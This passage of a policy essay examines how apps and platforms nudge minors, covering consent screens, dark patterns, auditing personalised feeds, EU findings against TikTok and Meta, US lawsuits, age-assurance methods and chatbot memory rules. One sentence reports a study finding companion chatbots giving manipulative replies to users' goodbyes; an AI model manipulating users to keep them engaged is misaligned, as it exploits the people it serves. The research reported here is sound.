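Parental controls don't depend on consent screens, and many parents use them. Ofcom's *Top trends from our latest look at UK children's online lives* reports that 84% of parents have at least one control or way of monitoring what their child spends online, while 15% have no restrictions. These controls address only spending. A spending limit can stop a boy from buying coins without changing how often the game prompts him to buy them. Among children who had recently bought something on a social or gaming site, 32%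 regretted purchases in games and 43% regretted purchases on social media.

Children also resist controls. In another ICO survey, of more than 4,000 children and their parents, 41% of the children had tried, successfully or not, to get round parental monitoring tools, according to MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026). One mother told Revealing Reality that whenever she set up parental controls on the gaming platform Roblox, her nine-year-old made a new account. Another set time limits on her 14-year-old daughter's phone, but when the school gave the girl an iPad, the girl argued that the limits shouldn't apply to a device her mother hadn't bought. Setting up controls falls mainly to parents, as Revealing Reality found in the first year of the study, and they may have to start again with every new device.

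### Does telling people about a nudge weaken it?

Experiments with defaults mostly suggest that disclosing a nudge makes little difference to its effect, so a notice without a formal choice may offer people little protection. *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on getting office workers to stand more, cites multiple studies in which telling people about a nudge, how it worked or what it was for did not significantly weaken it. Disclosure also did not change how free people felt in their choice.

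*Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* found that shoppers accepted a pre-packed grocery cart much more readily when they were told about the default. Disclosure can also strengthen a nudge. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to go along with a digital default when it was proactively disclosed. This may be because openness makes a company seem trustworthy.

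These results suggest that a nudge doesn't have to be secret to work, which is good news for supporters of nudging but rather bad news for anyone who hopes that notices will protect children. If a teenager opens the "Quiet evening?" alert just as often after reading why she got it, she may have wanted company, or she may have found the message hard to resist despite understanding it. The open rate is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to add the reason to half of the alerts at random and ask the teenagers the next day whether they were glad they had opened them.

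Adults' own accounts suggest that knowing about manipulative designs often isn't enough to resist them. In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021) showed 406 people in the UK, with an average age of 45, ten screens from online services for 10 to 40 seconds each. Nine of the screens contained dark patterns. After an explanation of each trick, participants rated how likely it was to influence them. They were generally aware that designs could manipulate them, but this did not equip them to resist. Younger respondents often recognised a dark pattern without being sure what harm it might do. The study measured how people expected to respond, not what they did, and some may have underestimated or overestimated their ability to resist.

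All of this evidence needs to be applied with care to teenagers and personalised nudges. It comes from office workers and grocery shoppers, not 13-year-olds. The defaults also stayed the same after disclosure, whereas personalised software can adapt. If an honest label made the girl less likely to open "Quiet evening?", the software would learn to send her something else.

People must also see the disclosure. *Nudgeability*, a review of when nudges work, observes that many people don't notice a nudge unless somebody points it out. It therefore calls a nudge transparent only if people can recognise how and why it would affect their choice. A nudge disclosed only in a privacy policy that nobody opens would not be transparent by this definition.

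### When the consent screen is itself a nudge

Consent screens also steer people, through their layout, their wording and often a default choice. Revealing Reality's *Towards a better digital future*, which explored families' views for the Children's Code, found that just reframing a question could completely change what people thought about an issue. It is therefore hard to know what a click on "accept" means.

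Suppose 1,000 teenagers see a screen with two equal buttons and 600 accept. Another 1,000 similar teenagers see a large green "yes" and a small grey "no", and 900 accept. The second layout produced about 300 of those 900 acceptances, but the company records all 900 as consent and can't tell which teenagers would have refused on the first screen.

Repeated requests, like colour, can push people to accept. Anna, one of the teenagers in Madrid, told Sánchez Chamorro and colleagues that TikTok kept asking for access to her contacts until she was so tired of it that she "would just accept". She had tried the settings, but found "another window, and another, and another". She accepted even though she understood that the process was made very complicated to get her to press "accept".

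A company seeking consent has a reason to apply only mild pressure, because it can work without provoking complaints. Morrison and colleagues describe an experiment in which the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tried to sell people insurance against identity theft. In one mild version, people who refused had to choose a reason worded to make them feel foolish. In an aggressive version, they had to read about identity theft while a timer counted down. The aggressive dark patterns were nearly four times as effective as an ordinary screen, but they provoked a powerful backlash. The mild ones also worked, without such a backlash. The Children's Code forbids nudging children into weaker privacy settings, but a mild nudge may be hard to distinguish from ordinary design.

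Some apps don't offer a choice. Revealing Reality found that players of Block Blast, a puzzle game that nearly a third of the children used, had to accept its terms and privacy policy to start, with no button to refuse. The policy mentioned a right to withdraw consent, but the researchers couldn't find a way to do so in the app.

### Has informed choice had a fair trial?

Defenders of informed choice can argue that when screens make refusal slow or impossible, children's clicks on "accept" are weak evidence of what they would do with a proper choice. They can make a similar argument about simpler explanations. Supercell, the maker of the game Brawl Stars, turned its privacy policy into a quiz that rewards correct answers with coins. But children see the quiz only if they go to the privacy policy page, so it is a poor test of whether a short, playful notice at the right moment would work.

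Some evidence suggests that young people refuse when refusal is easy and the benefit is immediate. Two 13-year-olds told Revealing Reality that they disconnected their devices from the internet while playing so that the games couldn't show them adverts, an option nobody had offered them. Children also seem to care about privacy. In the survey by BMG Research, 86% said that it mattered to them. Among those who had used a VPN, software that can hide a user's location, 30% did so to keep their activity private and 15% to avoid adverts based on their browsing history. But stated concern can give way to impatience. A 15-year-old in the Revealing Reality study said that she tried to avoid accepting cookies but sometimes clicked "accept all" because she couldn't be bothered with the settings.

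Teenagers can also act on harms they notice. One girl in Madrid hid TikTok on her phone and stayed off it for ten days, and another asked her mother to look after her phone while she studied. A notice might therefore work better if it came after a teenager had used the feed and could see how it was affecting her.

Research with adults gives this idea some support. Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues cite a study in which people got better at spotting dark patterns after researchers told them that some might be present. In their own survey, people who recognised such designs more easily also seemed better able to protect themselves, though the survey can't show which causes which. Family conversations may also help. MLex reports that in the ICO's survey, children whose families talked about online privacy every week tended to feel better protected by their settings. But these children may not actually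 be safer, and their families may differ from others in many other ways.

Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues describe "bright patterns", which use the techniques of dark patterns to steer people towards privacy, for example by preselecting "Do not agree". If many more people refuse on such a screen, they may have thought no more about refusing than people previously did about accepting. The default protects them without requiring them to think about it. That is a reason to set profiling to "off" by default for children, but a rise in refusals wouldn't show that families are making informed choices.

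A fairer trial of informed choice would start with profiling off and ask for consent later. After two weeks, the app could tell the girl: "You opened most of your alerts after ten at night. May we use this to decide when to send the next ones?" It would show two equally prominent buttons and not ask again for several months. The company would have data about her by then, so it could be far more specific than in September, although it still couldn't foresee every later alert. The company could randomly assign other new users to the usual sign-up screen, then check a month later which group could better explain what they had agreed to and which was happier with its choice.

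To have a real choice, a teenager must also be able to refuse without losing what she came to the app for. The ICO (2024) found that children see sharing their data as necessary to avoid social exclusion, and better wording will not change that if the only alternative is to leave the app where their friends are. In the EU, the largest platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. This comes closer to a real choice, because a teenager can turn off the personalised feed and stay with her friends.

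## Can outsiders find out how minors are being nudged?

A girl who switches to a feed without profiling has to take the company's word that the switch works. She can see that her videos have changed, but not whether the software has stopped using her history. To check, outsiders have to infer this from what appears on people's screens or obtain the company's records.

It also matters which kind of nudging outsiders are looking for, because evidence that a company uses autoplay doesn't show that it seeks out unhappy teenagers. Autoplay keeps people watching whoever they are. A feed that repeats whatever a user lingers on will show more dieting videos to a girl who pauses on them, just as it shows more football to a football fan. A company could go further by inferring that the girl feels worthless and choosing that moment to sell her something.

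### Why it is hard to check

Personalised feeds are hard for outsiders to inspect because each user's feed is different. A safety inspector can take apart one toy and learn about every copy, but two 14-year-olds on Instagram can get different alerts, and neither sees the other's. If one of them complains about an alert she got at 11 p.m., a researcher who signs up the next day won't receive it.

The alert may no longer exist. Kuaishou's software writes several texts for a video and keeps the one likely to draw the most clicks. Services also run trials that assign versions at random, so two accounts that behave identically may get different treatment. A difference that a researcher notices between accounts may therefore be due only to random assignment.

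There is usually no written rule to find, either. In an older system, an inspector might have found a line such as "if no messages for three days, send 'Quiet evening?'". In a system that learns, the reason for an alert lies in the model's weights, a huge set of numbers, and in an instruction to maximise something such as how often users open alerts. An inspector could therefore read all the code without finding any mention of loneliness.

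Researchers often use test accounts, which imitate a user and record what the service shows. A researcher can give an account a date of birth and make it linger on sad videos, but a real 14-year-old may have three years of swipes and pauses behind her, as well as friends who message her. Such a test may therefore miss what a service does with a rich profile. It may also exaggerate how many sad videos a child would be shown if the account watches every one to the end and ignores everything else, because almost no child behaves that consistently.

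### How many notifications a test needs

Suppose a researcher suspects that the invented app from the earlier example sends "Quiet evening? See who's still up" more often to lonely teenagers. She sets up two groups of test accounts. Accounts in one group come online late and never get messages, so that the app might treat them as lonely, while the others chat with each other during the day. In truth, the message makes up 12% of notifications to the "lonely" accounts and 8% of those to the others. The number of notifications she needs from each group is roughly:

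n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, 0.12 and 0.08. Setting *z₁* to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting *z₂* to 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.0736) / 0.0016, or about 880 notifications per group.

She is unlikely to test only one message, though. If she compares 20 messages and the app treats both groups alike, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the comparisons are independent. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 20 and accept a difference only if it passes the resulting 0.25% threshold. That raises *z₁* to about 3.02 and the number of notifications needed to about 1,670 per group. The next table shows how quickly this number grows as the difference shrinks.

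| Share of notifications, "lonely" accounts | Share, other accounts | Needed per group, one comparison | Needed per group, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4% | 180 | 340 |
| 12% | 8% | 880 | 1,670 |
| 12% | 10% | 3,840 | 7,300 |

The formula also assumes that notifications are independent, but those sent to the same account are not, since an app that sends an account a certain message on Monday is more likely to send it again on Tuesday. With 50 notifications per account and a correlation of just 0.05 between them, the researcher needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many notifications. She therefore needs 61 accounts per group instead of 18, or 116 if she compares 20 messages. At five notifications a day, the test takes ten days, during which the company may replace the message.

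If she finds a difference, she still has to explain it. Her "lonely" accounts also come online late, and the app may send "Quiet evening?" to everyone online at eleven. A third group that comes online late but gets plenty of messages would help show whether the prompt depends on signs of loneliness or on the hour.

The company faces none of these difficulties. If its app sends five alerts a day to each of a million teenagers, the company has daily records of five million alerts and of what each user did before and after them. It could answer the researcher's question from one day's records.

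### What leaks have shown

The leaked Facebook document from 2017 about "stressed" teenagers is still the best-known evidence on the use of young people's moods. Facebook denied that it offered a tool for targeting people by mood. It also said that the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data and that nobody had ever used it to target adverts.

Neither the document nor the denial is fully reliable. The document appears to have been sales material, and a sales team may promise more than its engineers can deliver, while a company in a scandal will want to play down what it can do. Even if the document was accurate, aggregated data could show that teenagers tend to feel worse on Sunday evenings without identifying which ones. An advertiser could use that to choose a time for everybody, but it would need to reach one girl in particular to exploit her bad evening.

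Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, made the more serious allegation to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. She testified that when a teenage girl deleted a selfie, advertisers saw a good moment to sell her a beauty product. That would be targeting an individual's weakness in the full sense, because the advert would respond to what one girl had just done and what that suggested about her feelings. Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality". Logs of which adverts followed deleted selfies could settle the matter, but only Meta would have them.

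### What test accounts have shown

In one of the larger tests of a feed, Amnesty International and two technical partners set up more than 30 automated TikTok accounts in 2023 that posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, nearly half the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful, about ten times as many as other accounts received. When researchers ran accounts by hand and rewatched such videos, the feed changed within 20 minutes.

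The comparison between the two kinds of account is good evidence that TikTok's feed responded to what an account watched, but it doesn't show that TikTok recognised distress. An account that rewatched cookery videos might have got a feed full of cookery just as quickly. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, an article on the EU's case against TikTok, Amnesty has since found that the platform still shows vulnerable users content that normalises self-harm and despair, despite safety measures TikTok has announced since 2024.

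Adverts should be easier to test in the EU, because the law bans adverts based on profiling minors. A researcher could create two sets of accounts with a stated age of 15, one that watches fitness videos and one that watches gaming videos. If the fitness accounts kept getting adverts for diet products while watching something unrelated, that would suggest the platform was using a profile. The videos need to be unrelated because a platform may match an advert to the video beside it without using a profile. The test would miss a video maker who takes money to praise a diet tea and doesn't say so. The recommender system would spread that video like any other, and might well send it to the girls most interested in dieting.

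The DSA requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive where anyone can search for an advert, such as one for a diet, and see who paid for it and the main criteria for choosing its audience. It doesn't require an archive of notifications, so somebody investigating a notification such as "Quiet evening?" needs a phone that received it.

Chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because the tester can hold the whole conversation. De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion chatbots respond to goodbyes and found replies that the companies were unlikely to publicise. But each conversation lasted only a few messages before the goodbye, so the test couldn't show how a companion uses what someone has confided over six months.

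### The European Commission's findings

The Commission can demand records that no researcher could get, and in 2026 it used this power against TikTok and Meta. All its findings so far are preliminary, so the companies can examine the evidence and reply before it decides whether they broke the law. If it rules against either company, it could fine that company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

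According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), when TikTok assessed its risks, it ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thinks TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and its parental controls take time and skill to set up. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to Gizmodo's *EU says TikTok's addictive design likely violates the law*.

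On 10 July the European Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook, set out in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). It accuses Meta of disregarding available information about the time minors spend on the two apps at night. It also says users can easily dismiss the time limits, including those Meta turns on by default for teenagers. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement.

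In both investigations, the Commission studied the company's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, along with scientific research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. This is a good way to find out what a company knew. A test account could not have revealed, for example, whether Meta had figures on teenagers' use at two in the morning and left them out of its risk assessment.

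In these two findings, the Commission mostly describes engaging design that applies to everyone. Recommendations depend on a profile, but the Commission objects to them here as one of several features that keep people scrolling. It does not accuse a company in either finding of singling out a teenager because she is lonely or anxious.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding "contestable" and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. Parents and researchers also have to judge the case largely from the Commission's announcement, whereas Meta can read the investigators' file.

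### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The Commission came closer to personalised nudging with its preliminary finding of 6 November on TikTok's "rabbit holes". *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports what officials told journalists about the investigation. They had spent two and a half years working out how to investigate such a feed. Besides reading TikTok's internal records, they studied about 20,000 videos, and brought in specialists in mental health and in how such systems are designed.

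They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including ones from the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One such video may be harmless, but hundreds in a row could make a girl feel that everyone eats less than she does. A moderator who checks videos one at a time would approve them all. Any harm would come from the sequence, which exists only on her phone.

Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation of how this happens. When a user repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. Martin reports that the Commission also examined TikTok's remedies and considers that attempts to vary the feed don't work, refreshing it helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" loses its effect after a while.

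Of the three findings on feeds and design, this one has the most to do with personal weakness, because the system shows a girl dieting videos precisely because she can't look away from them. But the same mechanism shows a boy football videos, and it needs no information about whether the dieting videos make her unhappy. If the Commission is right, TikTok's system exploits vulnerability without identifying it. That distinction may mean little to a parent, but it matters for the remedy, since a ban on inferring teenagers' moods would not affect this system. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want.

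TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents independent researchers from repeating the test to check the result.

One official said the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is encouraging for other outsiders because it suggests that a regulator can demonstrate a pattern from a system's behaviour without decoding its weights. But the investigators had TikTok's internal documents, which most researchers don't have.

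Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings also have implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. In July, the Commission was still investigating whether Facebook and Instagram create rabbit holes that exploit minors' inexperience.

### What American lawsuits have shown

In American lawsuits, each side can force the other to hand over documents, which has revealed details that test accounts would have missed. Courts have sealed or redacted many of these documents, so much of the material reaches the public late or not at all.

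One sealed document concerns Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the 14-page review, which TikTok wrote in March 2023 after journalists asked about the safety of teenagers. In 2021, TikTok had changed its algorithm to stop flooding people with harmful content. It kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people including Nasca, on the old version for up to a year to see whether the safer feed reduced the app's "stickiness".

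TikTok's reviewers went through the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, while almost 10% did break them. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that TikTok told Bloomberg it continued to invest in safety, including detection systems and teams that remove rule-breaking content.

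These figures show how concentrated one boy's feed had become, which no test account could have shown. They can't show that the feed caused his death or how it would have looked with the change, and they don't show that TikTok had classified him as depressed. The feed may only have followed what he watched, as in the Commission's account of rabbit holes.

In two weeks, three people who watched as much as Nasca would together get through more than the Commission's 20,000 videos. When a regulator analyses videos, the number of different accounts they came from is more useful to know than the number of videos.

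TikTok's experiment could have produced better evidence about harm than anything an outsider could collect. Since 10% of users stayed on the old feed, TikTok could compare them with everyone else to find out whether the change protected people. But Bloomberg reports that the company wanted to know how the change affected engagement. Randomly withholding a reminder from some users is a good way to measure its effect, but it is much harder to justify doing this with a protection when the users are children who don't know about the trial. Two US senators have asked TikTok why it included minors.

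New York's attorney general alleges that TikTok also tested a fake version of a safety tool. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes the allegations, which became public in October 2026. The tool, "Algo Refresh", is meant to let people reset their recommendations, for example to get away from disturbing videos. According to the complaint, in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of people who turned it on, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing. It then compared them with people who had the working version to see how the tool affected time on the app and advertising revenue. A product manager allegedly objected that the tool was about transparency and control, and wrote, "A placebo group completely conflicts with that."

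TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in practice. If the allegation is true, a researcher who tested Algo Refresh with a single account might have concluded that it worked or that it was useless, depending on which group the account was in. The complaint also alleges that even the working version changed the feed only temporarily, which matches the Commission's view that refreshing helps only briefly.

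TikTok allegedly chose which users got the placebo without regard to what was troubling them, so the experiment isn't evidence that the company targeted anyone's particular weakness. But everyone in it had just asked for a different feed, and some presumably had a pressing reason.

### The Meta settlement

The states' case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. They accused the company of designing addictive products for children, knowing they were dangerous, and of lying about it. Meta called the claims "unsubstantiated". ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the two sides settled on 26 August, a day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, denied under questioning that he had hidden information about the app's safety. Meta did not admit wrongdoing, and the agreement still needed court approval at the time.

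The terms cover several features that the Commission objects to. Users under 18 get a default daily limit of two hours, which only a parent can lift. Meta will stop showing them the number of likes and will offer them a feed without personalisation. Cobb (2026) reports in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* that the deal also includes an independent auditor.

The personalised feed is the default, so most teenagers will probably keep it. The time limit and the missing like counts apply to minors in general, regardless of how Meta profiles them. The auditor could be more useful to outsiders, depending on what Meta has to show it. An auditor with access to the notification models' objectives and experiment results could answer many of the questions that researchers can't, but checking only that the two-hour limit works would reveal nothing about how Instagram picks alerts.

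The settlement also ended the trial little more than a week after it began. Changes to the apps may help teenagers sooner than years of appeals would, but the states gave up the chance to question more witnesses in public and get a verdict on the evidence. In a separate case a few weeks earlier, a New Mexico judge found that Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and ordered it to pay $567 million. Meta said it would appeal. That ruling carries more weight than an allegation or a settlement, although contributing to a crisis is different from exploiting an individual teenager at a vulnerable moment.

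TikTok settled with Alabama in September for up to $300 million and agreed to change how the app works for teenagers there. Commission officials told journalists that this agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

### Getting access to the data

Under Article 40 of the DSA, the largest platforms must let approved researchers study data that isn't public, provided the research concerns systemic risks in the EU. This could spare researchers from waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. They apply to a national regulator, which for TikTok and Meta is the Irish one. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure.

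The detailed rules have applied since October 2025. They list examples of what researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of tests of new features. A researcher studying "Quiet evening?" could therefore request all alerts sent to a random sample of 13- to 17-year-olds in one month, along with the time of each alert and the user's recent activity. With data on thousands of real teenagers, she would no longer need to rely on 232 imaginary ones.

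A platform can ask for changes to a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest an alternative. Even access to public data has caused disputes. Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* lists such access among the subjects of the proceedings that the Commission opened against TikTok in February 2024, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta were making it too hard for researchers to get public data. Article 40 also leaves out smaller services, so it would not cover a companion app with two million teenagers among its users.

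Access is of little use if the company hasn't kept the right records. For each nudge, a log could record the time, a code for the account, the candidate messages, the one the software selected and the result it predicted. It could also record the objective the system was set to maximise and whether the user was part of an experiment. A person can read an objective, unlike a model's weights. If the objective is opens plus minutes of use, an inspector can see at once that it leaves out sleep.

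Such a log would also contain experiments the company has already run. Suppose the invented app sends a million alerts to its late-evening group in a month and, to keep learning, picks the message at random for one in ten of them. That gives about 33,000 random alerts for each of the three messages. An auditor could check how many of the teenagers were still in the app at one in the morning after each message. If 14% were still there after "Quiet evening?" and 11% after "Tonight's best goals", about 1,900 alerts of each kind would be enough to detect the difference. Even allowing for teenagers who got several alerts, 33,000 should be plenty.

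An auditor who could also run the model could test directly whether it targets weakness. She would take the record of a boy who has had no messages all week, change only that figure to 20 and see what the model recommends. If its top choice switches from "Quiet evening?" to the football clip, the system is responding to his isolation, whatever its designers intended. If other data also reveal his isolation, she would have to change those figures too. Nobody outside the company can run this test with a test account, because they can't see or change the data the model uses. An auditor using Ganapini and Panai's framework could include it in the product's audit.

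Keeping logs is also risky, because a list of every message that worked on a lonely 14-year-old is sensitive. Companies could replace names with codes, delete the logs after a year and let researchers analyse them only on secure computers. The KIDS Act, if the EU adopts it, would give companies more reason to keep logs, because it would require platforms to prove that they are safe.

Families can also supply data. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of their personal data, and a teenager could pass hers to researchers or install an app that records the notifications on her phone. This would give researchers real histories without the company's help. Under the same assumptions as before, testing one message would require 61 donors in each group, which is feasible for a university.

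Volunteers may differ from other teenagers, though, and those who most want to hide what they watch are unlikely to take part. Younger children would need a parent's agreement, and messages from friends would have to stay out of the data, since the friends haven't agreed. The copy a company provides may list the videos a girl watched without revealing why she was shown them. But donors can tell researchers things that no company has in its logs, such as whether they were lonely that week and how they slept after the alert.

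## What protection costs

A platform has to know which users are minors before it can treat them differently, and with millions of users it can't ask each one's parents. Checking ages reduces everyone's privacy. Rules against profiling may also remove personalisation that helps young people, make it harder for them to find information, or lead them to use services with fewer protections. Researchers have measured some of the errors in age checks and some effects of turning off feed personalisation, but the losses of helpful personalisation and of information are still mostly predictions.

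### Finding out who is a minor

The simplest form of age assurance is to ask for a date of birth, but a ten-year-old can type a false one. *Behavioural profiling for age assurance* (Shaffique and van der Hof, 2025) examines an alternative that Meta, TikTok and Google use, in which software estimates people's ages from what they do online. The software can draw on posts, likes, friends, private chats, purchases and even how someone uses a mouse. Meta's software checks, for example, whether friends wish a happy 14th birthday to a girl whose profile gives her age as 19. It also compares the ages people give on Facebook and Instagram.

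This method doesn't shut out children who have no passport, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. It also keeps working after sign-up, so it may catch a boy who got in with his father's credit card. But it requires profiling every user, and it gives the company a reason to collect more data, because more data may improve the estimates. Shaffique and van der Hof think it plausible that the estimates come from the same profiling companies do for commercial purposes. A rule meant to protect children from profiling could therefore give companies an excuse to continue it.

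Meta has not published how accurate its estimates are. Children often share devices with their families, which makes the estimates less reliable, and the software may misestimate the ages of people with disabilities or from cultures that were rare in its training data. Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose an app has a million users, 100,000 of them minors, and its software flags 90% of the minors but also wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so a third of the people it restricted would be adults, and it would still miss 10,000 minors.

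The main methods differ in what they collect and how they fail:

| Method | What the check uses | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date of birth | A date | Children lie |
| Behavioural profiling | Activity of all users, sometimes including private messages | Shared devices and unusual behaviour; little published data on accuracy |
| Face estimation | An image of the user's face | Estimates can be several years out, which matters most near the age limit |
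| Identity document | Usually a name, date of birth and photograph | Children borrow an adult's document; some people have none |
| Proof-of-age app | A document or similar proof once; afterwards the platform gets only a yes or no | Children borrow an adult's phone; some people have no document |

Estimating age from a face is the easiest of these to test. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested several programs in 2024, the best was wrong by an average of 3.1 years on one large set of photographs. If errors of that size followed a bell curve and were the same at every age, about 30% of 16-year-olds would pass as 18 or over. A platform could instead ask anyone estimated to be under 25 for other proof of age. Only about 1% of 16-year-olds would then pass on the estimate alone, but 78% of 22-year-olds would need other proof.

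Ursula von der Leyen announced an EU age-verification app in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Users prove their age once, for example with an identity card, and the app tells a platform only that they are over the age limit. The strongest version of this idea is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to confirm one fact without revealing anything else. Shaffique and van der Hof write that the EU's data protection authorities recommend the technique where the risk to privacy is high. They argue that because such methods exist, behavioural profiling may not be a proportionate way to check ages, and so may not be lawful.

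Regulators disagree about using behavioural profiling to check ages. The UK's ICO accepts it if it is proportionate, accurate enough and kept separate from other uses of the data, while Spain's regulator considers it unnecessary. Australia's eSafety Commissioner has suggested it as a second check, for instance to find children who got past the first one. That would make the app the better choice at sign-up, but some profiling would continue for as long as people lend their phones to children.

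### When a company gains by not knowing

The EU's current ban on showing profiled adverts to minors, like the wider ban in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, applies only where a company is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposed Act's articles on advertising and pricing also exempt traders from having to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. This exemption is meant to protect privacy, since otherwise every online shop might have to check its customers' ages. But together, the two provisions can reward a company for not finding out which of its users are minors.

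Suppose two companies each run a game with 100,000 players under 18, and profiled adverts bring in €5 a year more per player than ordinary ones. The first company estimates its players' ages, identifies 80,000 of the minors and gives up €400,000 a year. The second makes no attempt to find out players' ages and keeps all the extra revenue. Neither has broken the rule, but the company that tried to protect children is worse off. Some of the companies in the FTC's report were in a similar position, because their software could infer that a user was 13 but never 12.

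Regulators could reduce this incentive without requiring more data by taking into account everything a company already knows. If the second game's maker sells advertisers an audience of "students aged 14 to 17", it can hardly claim to be uncertain about their ages. The KIDS Act proposal and New York's new law go further by requiring companies to treat people as minors until a check shows otherwise. A company that doesn't check would lose its personalised feed for adults too, so it has a strong reason to check. Adults would then have to prove their age to keep the feed they have.

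The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, would avoid the problem by protecting everyone. EFF's *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026) describes age-verification mandates as "surface-level fixes" that expand surveillance and give a false sense of protection. It recommends stronger limits on profiling for people of all ages, a ban on charging users for privacy, and legal recognition of the browser signals people use to refuse tracking.

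Limits on profiling that apply to all ages would work for adverts but less well for feeds, because many adults want a personalised feed. Lawmakers could require profiling to be off by default for everyone and let people turn it on, but without an age check a 12-year-old could turn it on too.

### A chatbot that forgets

A 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday night that she doesn't want to be alive any more. On Tuesday she writes that she is giving her guitar to a friend. A chatbot that remembers Monday's conversation could ask whether she is safe and urge her to talk to someone, but one that doesn't might praise her generosity instead.

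Roeingh raises this dilemma about the limit on chatbots' memory in the proposed KIDS Act. According to the proposal's preamble, lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. Memory helps a company keep the girl talking, but it might also help the chatbot detect that she is in danger.

The proposal's exception for safety seems to cover Monday's message, but other cases are harder. One mention of a skipped lunch means little, but if a girl mentions one every few days for a month, it may be a sign of an eating disorder. The provider can see that pattern only if it has kept notes on ordinary conversations. If the exception is read too narrowly to allow those notes, the chatbot would miss the pattern. But a broad reading could let a provider store almost everything a teenager writes, since nearly any of it might turn out to be relevant to safety.

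A provider could keep a separate safety note instead of a full memory. After Monday's conversation, the note might contain only the date and the fact that the user had mentioned suicidal thoughts, and the software might delete it after a few weeks. The chatbot could use the note to respond to a possible crisis, but not to choose a topic or a goodbye. An auditor could test this by adding a note to a test account and checking whether anything changed except the safety replies. The note could still be wrong, for instance if the girl was quoting a song. If every chat then began with a helpline number, she might stop confiding in the chatbot.

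Any estimate of the harm from forgetting is a prediction, since it depends on how often a chatbot's memory would prevent harm. Gaps in the research companion Lita's memory show that a provider can't assume memory will be reliable. The chatbot's response on Monday also matters a great deal, and the rule doesn't stop it from responding well during that conversation.

Most of what minors would lose is less serious. A boy who uses a general chatbot for maths would have to explain each evening that he gets stuck on fractions. This would be annoying but not dangerous, and he could save his own summary and paste it in. A specialised maths app, which the proposal doesn't cover, could probably still keep a record of his mistakes.

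### Free expression and access to information

In the United States, a limit on personalised feeds has to survive the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, including the right to receive it. Two states have passed such laws:

| | California's SB 976 | New York's SAFE for Kids Act |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised feeds for minors | Only with verifiable parental consent | Only with verifiable parental consent |
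| Other limits | One hour a day by default | No alerts about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without separate parental consent |
| Age checks | By 2027, companies must assess whether a user is a minor | Companies must establish that a user is an adult before showing a personalised feed without parental consent |
| Position in late 2026 | A judge has refused to block the main rules; the companies have appealed | Due to take effect on 25 January 2027; an industry group has sued to stop it |

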